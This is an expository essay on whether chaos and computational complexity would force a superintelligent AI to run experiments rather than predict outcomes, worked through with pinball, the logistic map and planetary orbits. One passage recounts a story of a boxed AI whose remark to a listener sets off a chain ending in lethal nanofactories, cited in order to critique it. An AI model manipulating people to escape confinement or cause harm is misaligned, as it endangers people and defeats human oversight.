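# Chaos and computational complexity as limits on what an AI can predict without experiment

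## The argument and its terms

Some systems follow rules that physicists can write down exactly, yet nobody can predict their behavior for long. Mathematicians have two main explanations for this. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so forecasts eventually fail even if the equations are exact. In a computationally hard problem, the starting point may be known exactly, but working out the answer takes more steps than any computer will complete. The theories of chaos and computational complexity developed separately, for reasons unrelated to artificial intelligence. Since about 2010, writers on AI have used both to argue about whether a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, could do science by thought alone.

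A clinical trial takes years, while a large calculation may take hours. If calculation could stand in for most experiments, an AI could develop new medicines and machines about as fast as it could think. If it could not, progress would still wait for cells to grow and for prototypes to break. Those who expect the waiting to continue rely on an argument of roughly this form:

1. To skip an experiment, an agent must predict its result.
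2. To predict the result, the agent needs the initial state (the positions, speeds and other quantities from which a prediction starts) and a computation that leads from there to the result.
3. In a chaotic system, each further stretch of time requires an exponentially finer measurement of the initial state. In a hard computational problem, each increase in size multiplies the computing.
4. These are theorems, and no amount of intelligence gets round a theorem.
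5. So the agent has to run the experiment.

Participants in the debate agree that intelligence cannot overturn a theorem. They disagree about whether the theorems apply to the systems scientists actually experiment on, and about how much detail "predict its result" requires. For example, an engineer who wants to know whether a bridge will withstand a gale doesn't need to know the path of each air molecule.

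The last step also has a problem. If a system is so sensitive that no one can predict a run of it, a second run will not repeat the first, so watching one run reveals only that run's result. Only the statistics, such as how often the ball drains on the left, carry over from run to run, and a simulation, which computes the system's behaviour step by step from its rules, can often supply those too. Chaos alone is a stronger reason to doubt long-range plans than to run experiments.

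### Four obstacles

The debate usually begins with Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could analyse all these data. For such an intellect, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain". In *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence points out that Laplace's actual conclusion comes within the next two pages: a molecule of air moves as lawfully as a planet, and the only difference lies in our ignorance, which is why we need probability. Lawrence reads the passage as a list of what prediction requires: laws, data and computing, any of which can run short. He asks whether proving one of them irreducible would amount to an impossibility theorem for intelligences of Laplace's kind, and says he does not know.

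Physicists make similar distinctions. In *Predictability*, a long review, Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues distinguish between the quantity of data needed to describe a large body, the unavoidable uncertainty in the initial state, and imperfect knowledge of the laws. Splitting the computing side as well gives four obstacles, which helps in judging what an AI could do.

| Obstacle | What is missing | What would help |
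| --- | --- | --- |
| Unmeasurable detail | Further digits of the initial state | Finer instruments, down to the physical limit |
| Cost of computing | Time or memory for a calculation that people know how to set up | Faster machines, a better algorithm, or an approximation that is good enough |
| No shortcut, or no algorithm | Any way to the answer quicker than going through all the steps, or any general method at all | Nothing, as long as the question stays exact and general |
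| Unknown laws or facts | A mechanism nobody has found, a quantity nobody has measured | Observation and experiment, or inference from data that already exist |

These obstacles often occur separately. A codebreaker has the encrypted message and knows the encryption algorithm, so the only obstacle is the computation needed to decrypt it. When a new drug damages the liver because it binds to a protein that no one thought to test, the obstacle is a missing fact, and neither chaos nor computational complexity is involved.

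These limits also differ in what an experiment contributes. If a fact is missing, the experiment supplies it. If the computation would take too long, running the physical system replaces it, and this is sometimes much more efficient. If no algorithm exists, experiments may not help either. For example, someone who has watched a program run for a year without stopping still does not know whether it will ever stop.

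### Chaos, with the doubling map

Laplace's intellect knows the initial state exactly. Henri Poincaré asked what can be predicted when that state is known only approximately. His answer, as Cecconi, Falcioni and Vulpiani summarise it in *Complexity Characterization of Dynamical Systems Through Predictability*, was that long forecasts are reliable only when the law of motion does not amplify the initial uncertainty too quickly.

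Even a simple rule can amplify a small error in the starting value too quickly for prediction. One such rule repeatedly doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part. Starting from 0.30, it gives 0.60, then 0.20 (from 1.20), 0.40, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.20. Starting from 0.31, it gives 0.62, 0.24, 0.48, 0.96, 0.92 and 0.84. The gap doubles at every step, growing from 0.01 to 0.64 after six steps, and by then knowing one sequence is no help in guessing the other.

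The reason is easy to see in binary. Doubling a binary number moves every digit one place to the left, and dropping the whole part deletes the digit that has just crossed the point. Each step therefore removes one binary digit of the starting number. A decimal digit is worth about 3.3 binary digits, so someone who knows the starting number to ten decimal digits knows about 33 binary digits. After about 33 steps, all of those digits have been deleted, and the next value depends entirely on digits that nobody measured. Knowing twenty decimal digits would double the range of prediction to about 66 steps, but would require a measurement ten billion times finer.

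The general version uses the Lyapunov exponent, written λ, which is the average rate at which a small error grows in a chaotic system. An error that starts at size δ₀ has grown to roughly δ₀e^(λt) after a time t. Set that equal to the largest error one is willing to tolerate, Δ, and solve for the time:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

For the doubling map, λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step. With an initial error of one part in ten billion and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula gives a T of about 30 steps. The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is the time in which the error grows by a factor of about 2.7, which here is 1.4 steps. Boffetta and colleagues stress that λ describes the growth of infinitesimal errors averaged over very long times. Real forecasts have finite errors and cover a limited time, so T is a guide, and some stretches of a trajectory are much easier to predict than others.

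The argument from chaos depends on the fact that forecasting time in a chaotic system grows only with the logarithm of the initial precision. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, the fullest statement of the argument, call this "logarithmic returns". Each equal gain in forecasting time requires multiplying the precision by the same factor. They also list the sources of error. Instruments have finite precision, theories hold only in the range where people have tested them, computers round their numbers, and outside forces affect the system. Thermal noise and quantum uncertainty add error that no instrument can remove. An agent of unlimited intelligence could reduce most of these errors, but quantum uncertainty would remain, and in a chaotic system it eventually grows to the scale of everyday objects.

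Statistical predictions are still possible past the prediction horizon, which is the time after which a forecast is no better than the system's long-run statistics. For the doubling map those statistics are simple, because from almost every starting number the values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Someone who has used up the known digits of the starting number can still say correctly that the next value has a one in ten chance of lying below 0.1. Heninger and Johnson accept that this works for relatively simple chaotic systems, and that good statistics can support coarse-graining, the description of a system by averages or larger units instead of every detail. They add that in some systems the statistics themselves drift unpredictably or depend on where the system started. One has to find out case by case which kind a given system is.

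The doubling map also shows that predicting a chaotic system need not take much computation, a point the numbered argument obscures. The difficulty in predicting the map lies entirely in measuring the starting number. If that number is an exact fraction, a few multiplications give the value after a million steps, because one can calculate the required power of two by repeated squaring and keep only the remainder at each stage.

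The other concerns an observer who can measure again. Cecconi and colleagues imagine a sender who wants a receiver to follow a chaotic sequence to within a fixed tolerance. The sender transmits the rule once and the initial state to a fixed precision, then sends the current state each time the receiver's error grows to the tolerance. This takes an average of λ/ln 2 binary digits per step, which is exactly one for the doubling map, and the rate stays constant for as long as the sequence runs. So the exponential demand for precision applies when the observer can measure only at the start. Feedback control, which steers a system by repeatedly measuring and correcting it, likewise works because each forecast has to reach only as far as the next correction.

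### Complexity classes, and what has a proof

The argument from computing requires a measure of difficulty that does not depend on today's machines. Computer scientists use the rate at which the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with n, the size of the input. A complexity class is a set of problems that a computer can solve within a stated limit on that growth. Four classes are relevant to the argument.

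- P contains the problems solvable in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³.
- NP contains those whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Sudoku, extended to grids of any size, is an example: checking a completed grid is quick, whatever it took to complete it.
- PSPACE contains those solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long they take.
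- EXPTIME contains those solvable in exponential time, such as 2ⁿ steps.

Exponential running times grow much faster than polynomial ones. Suppose a computer performs a billion billion steps a second. For n = 100, a method that needs n³ steps finishes in far less than a microsecond, while one that needs 2ⁿ steps takes about 40,000 years. With the exponential method, a computer a thousand times faster could increase n by only about ten in the same time. The manageable problem size grows with the logarithm of computing speed, just as the prediction horizon grows with the logarithm of precision, which is perhaps why people so often conflate the two arguments.

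A problem is hard for a class of problems if one can translate every problem in the class into it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. A fast method for one complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in the class. A lower bound is a proof that every method needs at least a certain amount of time or memory, including methods that no one has thought of yet. Only a lower bound is sure to limit a superintelligence, which might find a fast method that people have missed despite decades of trying.

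The time hierarchy theorem proves that some problems in EXPTIME have no polynomial-time method. The proof constructs a program that takes the text of any other program, runs that other program on its own text for up to an exponential number of steps, and gives the opposite answer. A polynomial-time program finishes within that limit once the text is long enough, so the constructed program disagrees with every polynomial-time program on some input, and none of them solves the same problem. Perfect play in chess on boards of unlimited size (without a rule that cuts long games short) is complete for EXPTIME, so it provably has no polynomial-time method either.

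No such proof exists for NP. Most computer scientists believe that P differs from NP, but nobody has proved it, and anyone who argues that a task is beyond any AI because it is NP-hard is relying on that belief. P lies inside NP, NP inside PSPACE, and PSPACE inside EXPTIME. Since P and EXPTIME differ, at least one of the last three classes must be larger than the one before it, but nobody knows which.

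Some questions lie beyond every complexity class because no algorithm can answer them. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. The physicist Stephen Wolfram uses a related term, computational irreducibility, for systems whose outcome cannot be found in fewer steps than the system itself takes. His *Can AI Solve Science?* treats this as a hard limit on what AI can do for science.

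A proved lower bound usually concerns the worst case, which is the computation needed for the hardest inputs of a given size. The average case, over inputs drawn from a stated distribution, may be much easier. The bound also concerns exact answers and inputs that grow without limit. In chess, for example, the theorem about unlimited boards implies nothing about the ordinary board of 64 squares, and good play does not have to be perfect. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a wiki page from a research group that studies the future of AI, uses three games to sort tasks by how much room they leave for improvement on human skill. Tic-tac-toe leaves none, because people already play it perfectly. In pinball, neither people nor machines can plan beyond a few bounces of the ball. Chess leaves a great deal of room, and computers have been better than the best human players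 since 1997.

### The argument reaches AI

The first versions of the argument aimed at AI were short. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala attributes one to Anderson (2010) and another to Lawrence (2016). He summarises both as claiming that extra intelligence brings only limited benefit past a certain point, because an unpredictable environment forces an agent to spend exponentially more resources on evaluating possibilities. Sotala accepts that prediction has limits, but replies that this does not imply that humans are near them, or that going from below human ability to above it would take long. That reply still seems right, and a defender of the argument has to answer it with evidence about particular tasks.

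Later versions of the argument emphasised different limits. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, modelled a reasoning agent in Bayesian terms and argued that it faces important limits in improving its predictions by modifying itself. Vastola (2020), in *Can Brazilian butterfly flaps destroy the universe?*, added quantum mechanics, incompleteness and the physics of computing to chaos, and concluded that together they "force Laplace's demon to become a scientist".

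A contributor to LessWrong, an internet forum with a long-standing interest in superintelligence, disputed the claim that an AI with a giant computing centre could simulate the physical world and so do without trial and error. The contributor objected that this assumes a computer can simulate such systems accurately and in reasonable time. Simulations of continuous processes advance in small time steps, and smaller steps make them more accurate but slower. Circuit designers therefore use quick, rough simulations while they work and a slow, detailed one before they send a board to be made, and the finished board can still behave in ways they didn't expect. The contributor concluded that an AI would likewise find good approximate solutions very quickly but would still have to test them. This is a convincing argument against perfect simulation, but it doesn't establish how many tests the AI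 would need, and the pace of research depends heavily on that number.

The version of the argument based on chaos works best against elaborate plots. AI Impacts describes a kind of story that used to circulate, in which an AI shut in a box makes a remark that slightly alters its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation, setting off a chain of events that ends in lethal nanofactories. Such a chain would pass through a chaotic system at some point, and no intelligence could compute what would happen after that. But AI Impacts concedes that few people's worries depend on stories like this. It also rejects the idea that people helped by narrower AI systems could compete with a superintelligence, because many things that humans do badly show no sign of being inherently unpredictable.

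Critics disputed the step from limits on prediction to limits on ability. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that if chaos is common and planning requires prediction, then capable humans should be impossible too. Since capable humans exist, it says, the real question is how much predictable structure people have yet to discover. When Heninger (2023) offered pinball as proof that skill has a limit, a commenter under *You can't predict a game of pinball* objected that an idealised table with no player cannot show where a player's limit lies. Another, in the discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, noted that expert players keep the ball where they can still act on it. All of these objections target the first premise. An agent that can choose its plans will prefer those whose results it can predict or correct along the way, and it does not need to predict the results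 of the plans it rejects.

In a recent version of the argument, *Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) combines the horizon formula with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which states that any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. The paper claims that no algorithmic agent can compute its own maximal prediction horizon for arbitrary chaotic environments. It only sketches a proof, and the claim, if it holds, is about a method that would work for every environment. Weather services do without such a method, learning how far ahead their forecasts are useful by comparing old forecasts with the weather that followed.

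## Pinball and the growth of measurement errors

Pinball is hard to predict only because an observer does not know precisely where the ball starts. Physicists know the laws that move the ball, the geometry is simple, and an ordinary computer could follow an idealised ball through thousands of bounces in a moment.

In *You can't predict a game of pinball*, Heninger models only the three round disks near the top of the table, which sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Each disk has radius R, and the gap between any two is at least L. The ball moves at constant speed across a flat, frictionless board and bounces off the disks as light bounces off a mirror. The player wants to keep the ball among the disks for as long as possible, because while it is there it cannot get past the flippers, the two paddles at the bottom of the table.

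### Twelve bounces

Take two possible paths of the ball that approach a disk in parallel, a tiny distance db apart. The first path is off-centre by a distance b, which means that a parallel line through the centre of the disk lies b away from it. It meets the disk at an angle θ round from the point of a head-on hit, where b = R sin θ. The second path lands slightly further round, at an angle larger by dθ, and the two small quantities are related by

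db = R cos θ dθ

If a mirror tilts by an extra dθ, the reflected ray turns by 2dθ. The two paths therefore leave the disk at an angle of 2dθ to each other, and once they have crossed a gap of at least L, they are at least 2L dθ apart. Substituting for dθ gives

new error ≥ 2L db / (R cos θ) ≥ (2L/R) db

where the last step holds because cos θ is never more than 1. Each bounce multiplies the error by at least 2L/R, so N bounces multiply it by at least (2L/R)^N.

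With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, each bounce multiplies the error by 5. An error of one atom's width, 10⁻¹⁰ m, grows by 5¹², or about 244 million, in twelve bounces, and reaches 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one path hits the next disk dead centre, the other misses it. Nobody would notice the error for most of that time, since it is only 0.04 mm after eight bounces and 1 mm after ten. For the same reason, a player who wants twelve bounces has to launch the ball into a window about an atom wide.

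The derivation makes two simplifications, one that understates how fast the error grows and one that overstates it. First, it ignores the distance db between the two paths at the disk. Including that distance makes the factor 1 + 2L/R, or 6, and an atom-sized error then takes 11 bounces to reach the size of a disk. Second, the derivation treats the ball as a point. A steel ball of 80 g, about the weight of a real pinball, is 2.7 cm across, so its centre bounces off circles of radius 3.35 cm across gaps of only 2.3 cm. On that table the error roughly triples at each bounce, and an atom-sized error takes about 18 bounces to reach the size of a disk. The error grows exponentially either way, so Heninger's factor of 5 is adequate for what follows.

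### How small the first error can be

Heninger argues that no intelligence could predict the ball's path beyond twelve bounces, because nobody can set the ball's position more precisely than the width of an atom. Heninger bases this on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which an object's momentum becomes less certain as its position is more precisely defined. The principle does apply to a pinball, but for an object that heavy it only starts to matter at a scale far smaller than an atom. The position of the ball's centre is an average over about 10²⁴ atoms, so it can be much more precise than the position of any one of them.

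If the centre of a ball has a spread a in position, the uncertainty principle gives its velocity a spread of at least ħ/(2ma), where m is the ball's mass and ħ is about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Over a flight of time t, the velocity spread adds at least ħt/(2ma) to the position error. The total, a + ħt/(2ma), is smallest when the two terms are equal, at a = √(ħt/2m), where it is 2a. For an 80 g ball and a flight of 0.1 seconds, this minimum is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ m, about six million times smaller than an atom. *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse* (Albrecht and Phillips, 2012) uses this calculation for colliding balls, with an extra factor of √2 because both balls move.

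An initial error grows to 2 cm after ln(2 cm / initial error) / ln 5 bounces, which is the horizon formula with bounces in place of time.

| Error in the ball's position at the start | Bounces until it reaches 2 cm |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 mm | 3.3 |
| 0.001 mm | 6.2 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ m, an atom's width | 11.9 |
| 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ m, the quantum limit | 21.6 |

So the limit in principle is about 22 bounces, not 12. This correction hardly helps anyone predict the game, because ten million times more precision adds only ten bounces, or about one second of pinball at ten bounces a second.

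The number of collisions that can be predicted depends heavily on the table and on what is bouncing. For a game of billiards, Albrecht and Phillips assume that balls of radius 2.9 cm travel a metre between collisions. Each collision then multiplies the error by about 70, and after only 8 collisions quantum uncertainty decides which ball gets hit next. For bumper cars, they calculate that this takes 25 collisions. For molecules of air and water, it takes less than one. A nitrogen molecule's quantum spread, for example, is already larger than the molecule by its first collision.

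Ordinary disturbances spoil a forecast of pinball long before quantum mechanics does. Heninger mentions imperfections in the ball, the board and the launcher, all much larger than an atom. Warming a steel disk by a thousandth of a degree also moves its edge by more than an atom's width. Even a ball "at rest" in a room-temperature launcher jitters at about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second. Over one flight, this shifts the ball by a million times the quantum limit, which brings the number of predictable bounces back down to 13. Heninger's figure is therefore about right for a ball at room temperature, but the reason is heat, not quantum mechanics. Air lowers the number further, to about eight by a rough estimate, because a sideways draught of one centimetre per second pushes the ball some 50 nanometres off course in a single flight.

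None of these limits is final, because someone could cool the ball, pump out the air and measure whatever disturbances remain. But the list of things to measure grows quickly. *A Deterministic Model of Free Will* (Palmer, 2025) recounts a calculation by the physicist Michael Berry, who found that after about 50 collisions between billiard balls, the gravity of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe makes a ball's direction completely uncertain.

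### Steering instead of predicting

Heninger writes that professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and then shoot it up a particular ramp, which scores well and returns the ball to the flippers. They don't try to forecast a dozen bounces. A caught ball comes to rest in the same place however it arrived, so each catch erases the errors that had built up. Heninger finds the resulting game rather boring, and guesses that designers make some ramps release extra balls to bring the chaos back.

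These players succeed by avoiding the chaotic region, but a system can also be held steady inside one. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke's *Controlling Chaos* (1990) starts from the fact that a chaotic system typically contains infinitely many unstable periodic orbits, motions that would repeat forever if nothing disturbed them. On Heninger's table, for example, the ball can bounce straight back and forth along the line between the centres of two disks. Any error throws the ball off this line within a few bounces, but a tiny push can correct the error while it is still tiny.

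The logistic map, a standard example of chaos, illustrates the method. It repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with rx(1 − x). With r = 3.9 the sequence is chaotic, but the value x = 1 − 1/r, about 0.744, stays fixed. Near this fixed point, each step multiplies a deviation by 2 − r = −1.9. A deviation of 0.001 becomes −0.0019, then 0.0036, and after about ten steps the sequence again varies over its whole range.

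Suppose a controller can adjust r slightly before each step. Near the fixed point, raising r by a small amount raises the next value by x(1 − x) = 0.191 times that amount. To cancel a deviation of −0.0019 at the next step, the controller must raise r by 0.0019/0.191, or about 0.01. With r = 3.91 for one step, the value lands within about 0.00001 of the fixed point. The controller then measures again and makes a much smaller correction.

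If r may change by at most 0.08, the controller can cancel only deviations smaller than about 0.008, so it has to wait until the chaotic sequence comes that close, which it eventually does. Ott and colleagues found that the average wait grows as a power of the precision demanded, so smaller permitted changes mean a longer wait. *Persistence of Li-Yorke chaos in systems with relay* (2017) describes a simulation with the same values, in which the logistic map drives a set of oscillators. The controller came on at step 50 and went off at step 400. The oscillators settled into a regular motion about 70 steps after it came on and became chaotic again about 50 steps after it went off. Fifty steps is roughly how long a computer's rounding error takes to grow to full size at a factor of 1.9 per step.

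This does not require the system's equations, because Ott and colleagues showed how to find the unstable orbit, and its response to a small push, from a record of measurements. Within the year, experimenters had the method working on a physical system and could switch it between two orbits at will. Ott and colleagues considered chaos an advantage, because small adjustments can hold a chaotic system on any of many different orbits, whereas they only slightly shift the rhythm of a system with one stable rhythm. The original method does not carry over directly to frictionless systems such as Heninger's table, but *Controlling Hamiltonian chaos* presents an extension that does.

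### How much measurement control needs

Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with feedback, gives an exact minimum for the amount of measurement this kind of steering requires. Suppose a controller knows that the ball is within a certain distance of its planned path, and the next bounce makes that distance five times larger. To regain its earlier precision, the controller has to learn which fifth of the enlarged range the ball is in, which takes log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits (binary digits), of measurement. By the data-rate theorem, no controller can do it with less. If measurements supply fewer bits per step than log₂ of the growth factor, the system escapes control. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* extends the bound to noisy communication links.

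Meeting the bound is also nearly enough to control the system. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) considers a controller that receives one message per step, chosen from a fixed list, while random noise disturbs the system. It proves that the smallest list that works has as many messages as the growth factor rounded down, plus one. Pinball therefore needs six messages. With only five, each slice of the range would stretch back to exactly the full range at the next bounce, leaving no room for noise, whereas with six it stretches to five-sixths. For the logistic map near its fixed point, where the factor is 1.9, two messages are enough, one for "too high" and one for "too low".

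These results concern linear systems, in which effects are proportional to causes. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) reports the same minimum for holding a nonlinear system near an equilibrium, but treats bringing the system there from far away as a fundamentally different problem. For pinball, then, 2.3 bits per bounce is the minimum needed to keep the ball near a path it is already on.

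Predicting N bounces in advance also takes 2.3N bits, but the observer needs all of them at the start. For a thousand bounces, that is about 2,300 bits, which means knowing the ball's position to about 700 decimal digits, when quantum mechanics allows about 15. A controller that keeps the ball within a millimetre of its path for a thousand bounces needs the same total information, but it can collect it gradually by measuring the ball's position to a fifth of a millimetre at each bounce, which a good camera can do.

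With feedback, an agent can steer a chaotic system without impossible precision, but it has to keep measuring the system for as long as it steers. No amount of intelligence lowers the 2.3 bits per bounce. The control of chaos is therefore poor evidence that an AI could manage without experiments. It is much better evidence that an AI able to observe and act on a system could achieve a great deal there without long forecasts.

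### The dispute about skill

Heninger argues from the pinball calculation that chaos limits skill, because a player who cannot predict what will happen cannot plan a strategy that does consistently well. Heninger and Johnson generalise this to "diminishing returns to intelligence" in any system that is provably chaotic. They grant that a superintelligence could do much better than humans at many tasks, and claim only that some tasks have a low limit on performance.

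Heninger anticipated the objection that this argument would rule out skilled humans too, and replied that professionals avoid the chaotic part of the table. That reply concedes most of the point, because if good players can keep scoring without letting the ball rattle among the disks, the twelve-bounce limit doesn't restrict their score.

In the discussion under Heninger and Johnson's essay, one commenter imagined an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. The commenter argued that its owners would have no reason to ask for impossible forecasts. They would ask for plans to solve their problems, and the oracle would choose plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things. Another commenter complained that the essay conflates two claims. In this commenter's view, a superintelligence would not be omniscient, but we can infer little from that about how far it could surpass people.

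The critics have the stronger argument about pinball. Heninger's inference still holds when the goal lies beyond the prediction horizon and the agent can act only once, at the start. For example, a superintelligence that could not touch the table would do no better at betting on which disk the ball will hit on its thirtieth bounce than someone who knew the long-run averages. How many important tasks resemble that bet is an empirical question. The critics also pointed out that any argument for a low ceiling on AI's abilities has to allow for the progress that people can still expect to make.

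### When control fails

One commenter in the same discussion called chaotic systems "steerable systems", since small pushes have large effects in them. The commenter argued that an agent with even a weak influence and finite precision could direct such a system as far into the future as it liked. Another commenter under the essay agreed, "but only with ongoing intervention". An agent that loses contact with a chaotic system soon loses control of it, as happened in the simulation with the oscillators. An agent that never had access, because it can only watch or because the events are over, has to rely on prediction. Access is a much larger problem for steering the weather, which comes up often in this debate.

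Control also fails if it is too slow. Someone who needs 0.2 seconds to see the ball and react can correct it only at every second bounce, by which time the error has grown 25-fold and each measurement has to supply 4.6 bits. If they could correct it only at every twelfth bounce, each measurement would have to be accurate to the width of an atom. *On the complexity of linear systems* (2023) works through examples with a channel that carries 8 bits per use. No strategy could keep the error within a set tolerance without measuring one system at least 1.2 times a second and a second, unstable system at least 1.63 times a second.

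Some systems change too fast for any equipment to measure them, compute a correction and apply it in time. *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* (Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis, 1994) addresses this by computing each correction one or more cycles before it is due. The controller then has to predict across those cycles, and each cycle multiplies the precision it needs by the error growth factor.

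The corrections must be strong enough as well as fast enough. The permitted changes in r cancel deviations only up to a certain size, so a large enough random kick pushes the system too far away to correct. Ott and colleagues found that the method works only if such kicks are rare. The system then spends most of its time on the chosen orbit, with occasional bursts of chaos that last until it comes back within range of the controller.

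Finally, other agents may also be trying to steer the system. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay noted that a well-calculated push can start a large ripple in a chaotic system, but that other controllers with tighter feedback loops can cancel it with much less intelligence. In pinball, for example, a well-calculated launch achieves little if someone else controls the flippers.

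## Planets and the cost of computing chaotic motion

Astronomers cannot correct a planet's path, so they have to rely on prediction. They know the law of gravity very accurately, and outside forces barely disturb the planets. This makes the planets a good test of the claim, often made alongside the argument from chaos, that following a chaotic system for longer takes exponentially more computing, even from a perfectly known start. The number of decimal places needed in the calculation grows only in proportion to the time simulated, although the precision of the initial measurement has to grow exponentially. *Newton vs the machine* (Breen, Foley and colleagues, 2019) incorrectly states that computing the motion of three bodies can require "an exponentially growing number of decimal places".

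### Digits and steps

The doubling map uses up one binary digit of its starting number at each step, so a computer that follows it for a thousand steps has to start with about a thousand extra digits. In a system with Lyapunov exponent λ, an error grows by a factor of e^(λT) over a time T, and the computer has to carry

extra binary digits = λT / ln 2

Doubling the simulated time T doubles both the number of steps and the length of the numbers in each step. Computers can multiply long numbers in a time nearly proportional to their length, so the total work grows roughly as the square of T.

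Planets move continuously, which adds a complication. The simplest way to compute their motion, Euler's method, treats each planet's velocity as constant for a short time-step and then updates it. The error is roughly proportional to the length of the step, so each further decimal digit of accuracy takes ten times as many steps. With this method the work really does grow exponentially with the time simulated. A better method describes the motion within each step by a power series, and gains digits by adding terms instead of shortening the step. The number of terms grows in proportion to the number of digits, so the total work grows roughly as the cube of the time. That is worse than the square, but nowhere near exponential. (Close encounters between bodies still force the computer to take shorter steps for a while.)

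### The Solar System

The astronomer Jacques Laskar found in 1989 that the inner Solar System is chaotic, with a Lyapunov time of about 5 million years. An error in the Earth's position grows about tenfold every 10 million years. In *Is the Solar System stable?* (2012), Laskar explains that an error of 15 metres today becomes about 150 metres after 10 million years and about 150 million kilometres after 100 million years. The latter is the Earth's distance from the Sun, so the forecast no longer indicates where on its orbit the Earth is.

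| Error in the Earth's position now | Time until it reaches 150 million km | Extra binary digits the computer needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 m | 100 million years | 33 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ m, an atom's width | 210 million years | 70 |
| 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ m, the Planck length | 460 million years | 153 |
| 1.5 × 10⁻⁸⁹ m | 1 billion years | 332 |

A billion-year forecast would need an impossible measurement, some 10⁵⁴ times finer than the Planck length, the scale below which physicists expect the ordinary notion of distance to break down. Storing each number to the matching precision would take 332 binary digits, or about 42 bytes. The calculation would be possible but long, because Mercury completes about four billion orbits in that time and the computer has to work through them in order. By a rough estimate, it would take one ordinary processor core centuries, though purpose-built hardware could shorten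 that considerably.

Existing measurements of the outer planets are not precise enough to show whether their motion is chaotic. *Are numerical theories irreplaceable?* (2017) describes simulations in which these planets move chaotically from some starting positions and regularly from others, all consistent with observations.

Beyond 100 million years, Laskar treats a computed path as only one of many possible futures. In 2008 he and Mickaël Gastineau ran 2,501 simulations of the next 5 billion years, all compatible with what astronomers know about the planets today. Each simulation ran on its own supercomputer core, and the whole set took about six months. In about 1% of them, Mercury's orbit stretched enough to allow a collision with Venus or the Sun. The sampling error on that figure is about 0.2 percentage points. No experiment could have supplied this estimate, and it is useful even though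 nobody can say whether Mercury's orbit will actually stretch that far.

The statistics depend heavily on the physical laws used in the simulation. General relativity changes the slow rotation of Mercury's orbit by only 0.43 seconds of arc per year, but this keeps the orbit further from a resonance with Jupiter. Leaving relativity out of the simulation raises the chance of a collision from about 1% to 60%. A small gap in knowledge of the laws could therefore ruin a statistical forecast that would hold up under any realistic error in the initial state.

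Coarse-graining greatly reduces the computation needed. In earlier work, Laskar averaged over the planets' motion around their orbits and kept only the slow changes in the orbits' shapes and tilts. The averaged equations have 153,824 terms, but they can be solved in steps of about 500 years, whereas a conventional method needs half-day steps to follow Mercury. Solving them is about a thousand times faster than solving the full equations, though they become less accurate as a collision approaches.

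In 1994 Laskar also used the chaos in planetary orbits to look for a possible collision. He simulated the planets for 500 million years, then ran four more simulations from positions shifted by 15 metres, and kept whichever gave Mercury the most elongated orbit. After 13 rounds, covering less than 3.5 billion years, Mercury's orbit could cross Venus's. The same procedure produced no collisions when he applied it to Venus, the Earth and Mars. Small changes can therefore move a chaotic system far from its original path, but not necessarily to any chosen outcome.

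### Where the cost does grow exponentially

The exponential claim is correct for three related problems. One is following a whole probability distribution instead of a single path. Six numbers give a planet's position and velocity, so eight planets need 48. A grid that divides each number's range into ten parts has 10⁴⁸ cells, and each additional planet multiplies that by a million. Laskar avoided the grid by sampling. The accuracy of a sampled percentage depends on the number of runs, not the number of dimensions, so a few thousand runs are enough for most questions. Plain sampling takes a lot of computing only for very rare events, since a one-in-a-billion outcome takes billions of runs to show up.

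Complexity theory compares the number of steps in a computation with the length of its input, so the number of steps also grows exponentially when the input includes the time to simulate, written in decimal digits. The number 10³⁰ has only 31 digits, but a simulation that advances one year at a time needs 10³⁰ steps to cover that many years. Each additional digit multiplies the work by ten unless a formula allows the computer to skip ahead. This limits predictions about the extremely distant future, but it doesn't make each year harder to compute than the one before.

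The remaining case is that of worst-case differential equations, which describe how a quantity changes from moment to moment. Kawamura (2010), in *Lipschitz Continuous Ordinary Differential Equations are Polynomial-Space Complete*, considers equations of the form

h′(t) = g(t, h(t)), with h(0) = 0 and t running from 0 to 1

Here g gives the rate of change at each moment, and h is the resulting path. Kawamura assumes that a computer can find n digits of g in a time polynomial in n. He also assumes that g satisfies the Lipschitz condition, which requires a constant Z such that

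|g(t, y₀) − g(t, y₁)| ≤ Z |y₀ − y₁|

Under this condition, a small gap between neighbouring paths grows by at most a factor of e^Z over the whole interval, so errors stay under control. Even so, Kawamura proves that h can be PSPACE-complete, which means that finding its digits can be as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

The proof builds a computer into the equation. The digits of h(t) store the computer's memory, and g moves h from one memory state to the next in a tiny slice of time. Exponentially many slices fit before t reaches 1, so h can carry out an exponentially long calculation. The Lipschitz condition makes this difficult, because each digit can influence only digits much further along. Kawamura therefore arranges the memory as a table in which each entry changes by −1, 0 or 1, depending only on the entry one row higher. He then proves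 that a machine with this restriction can still solve every problem in PSPACE.

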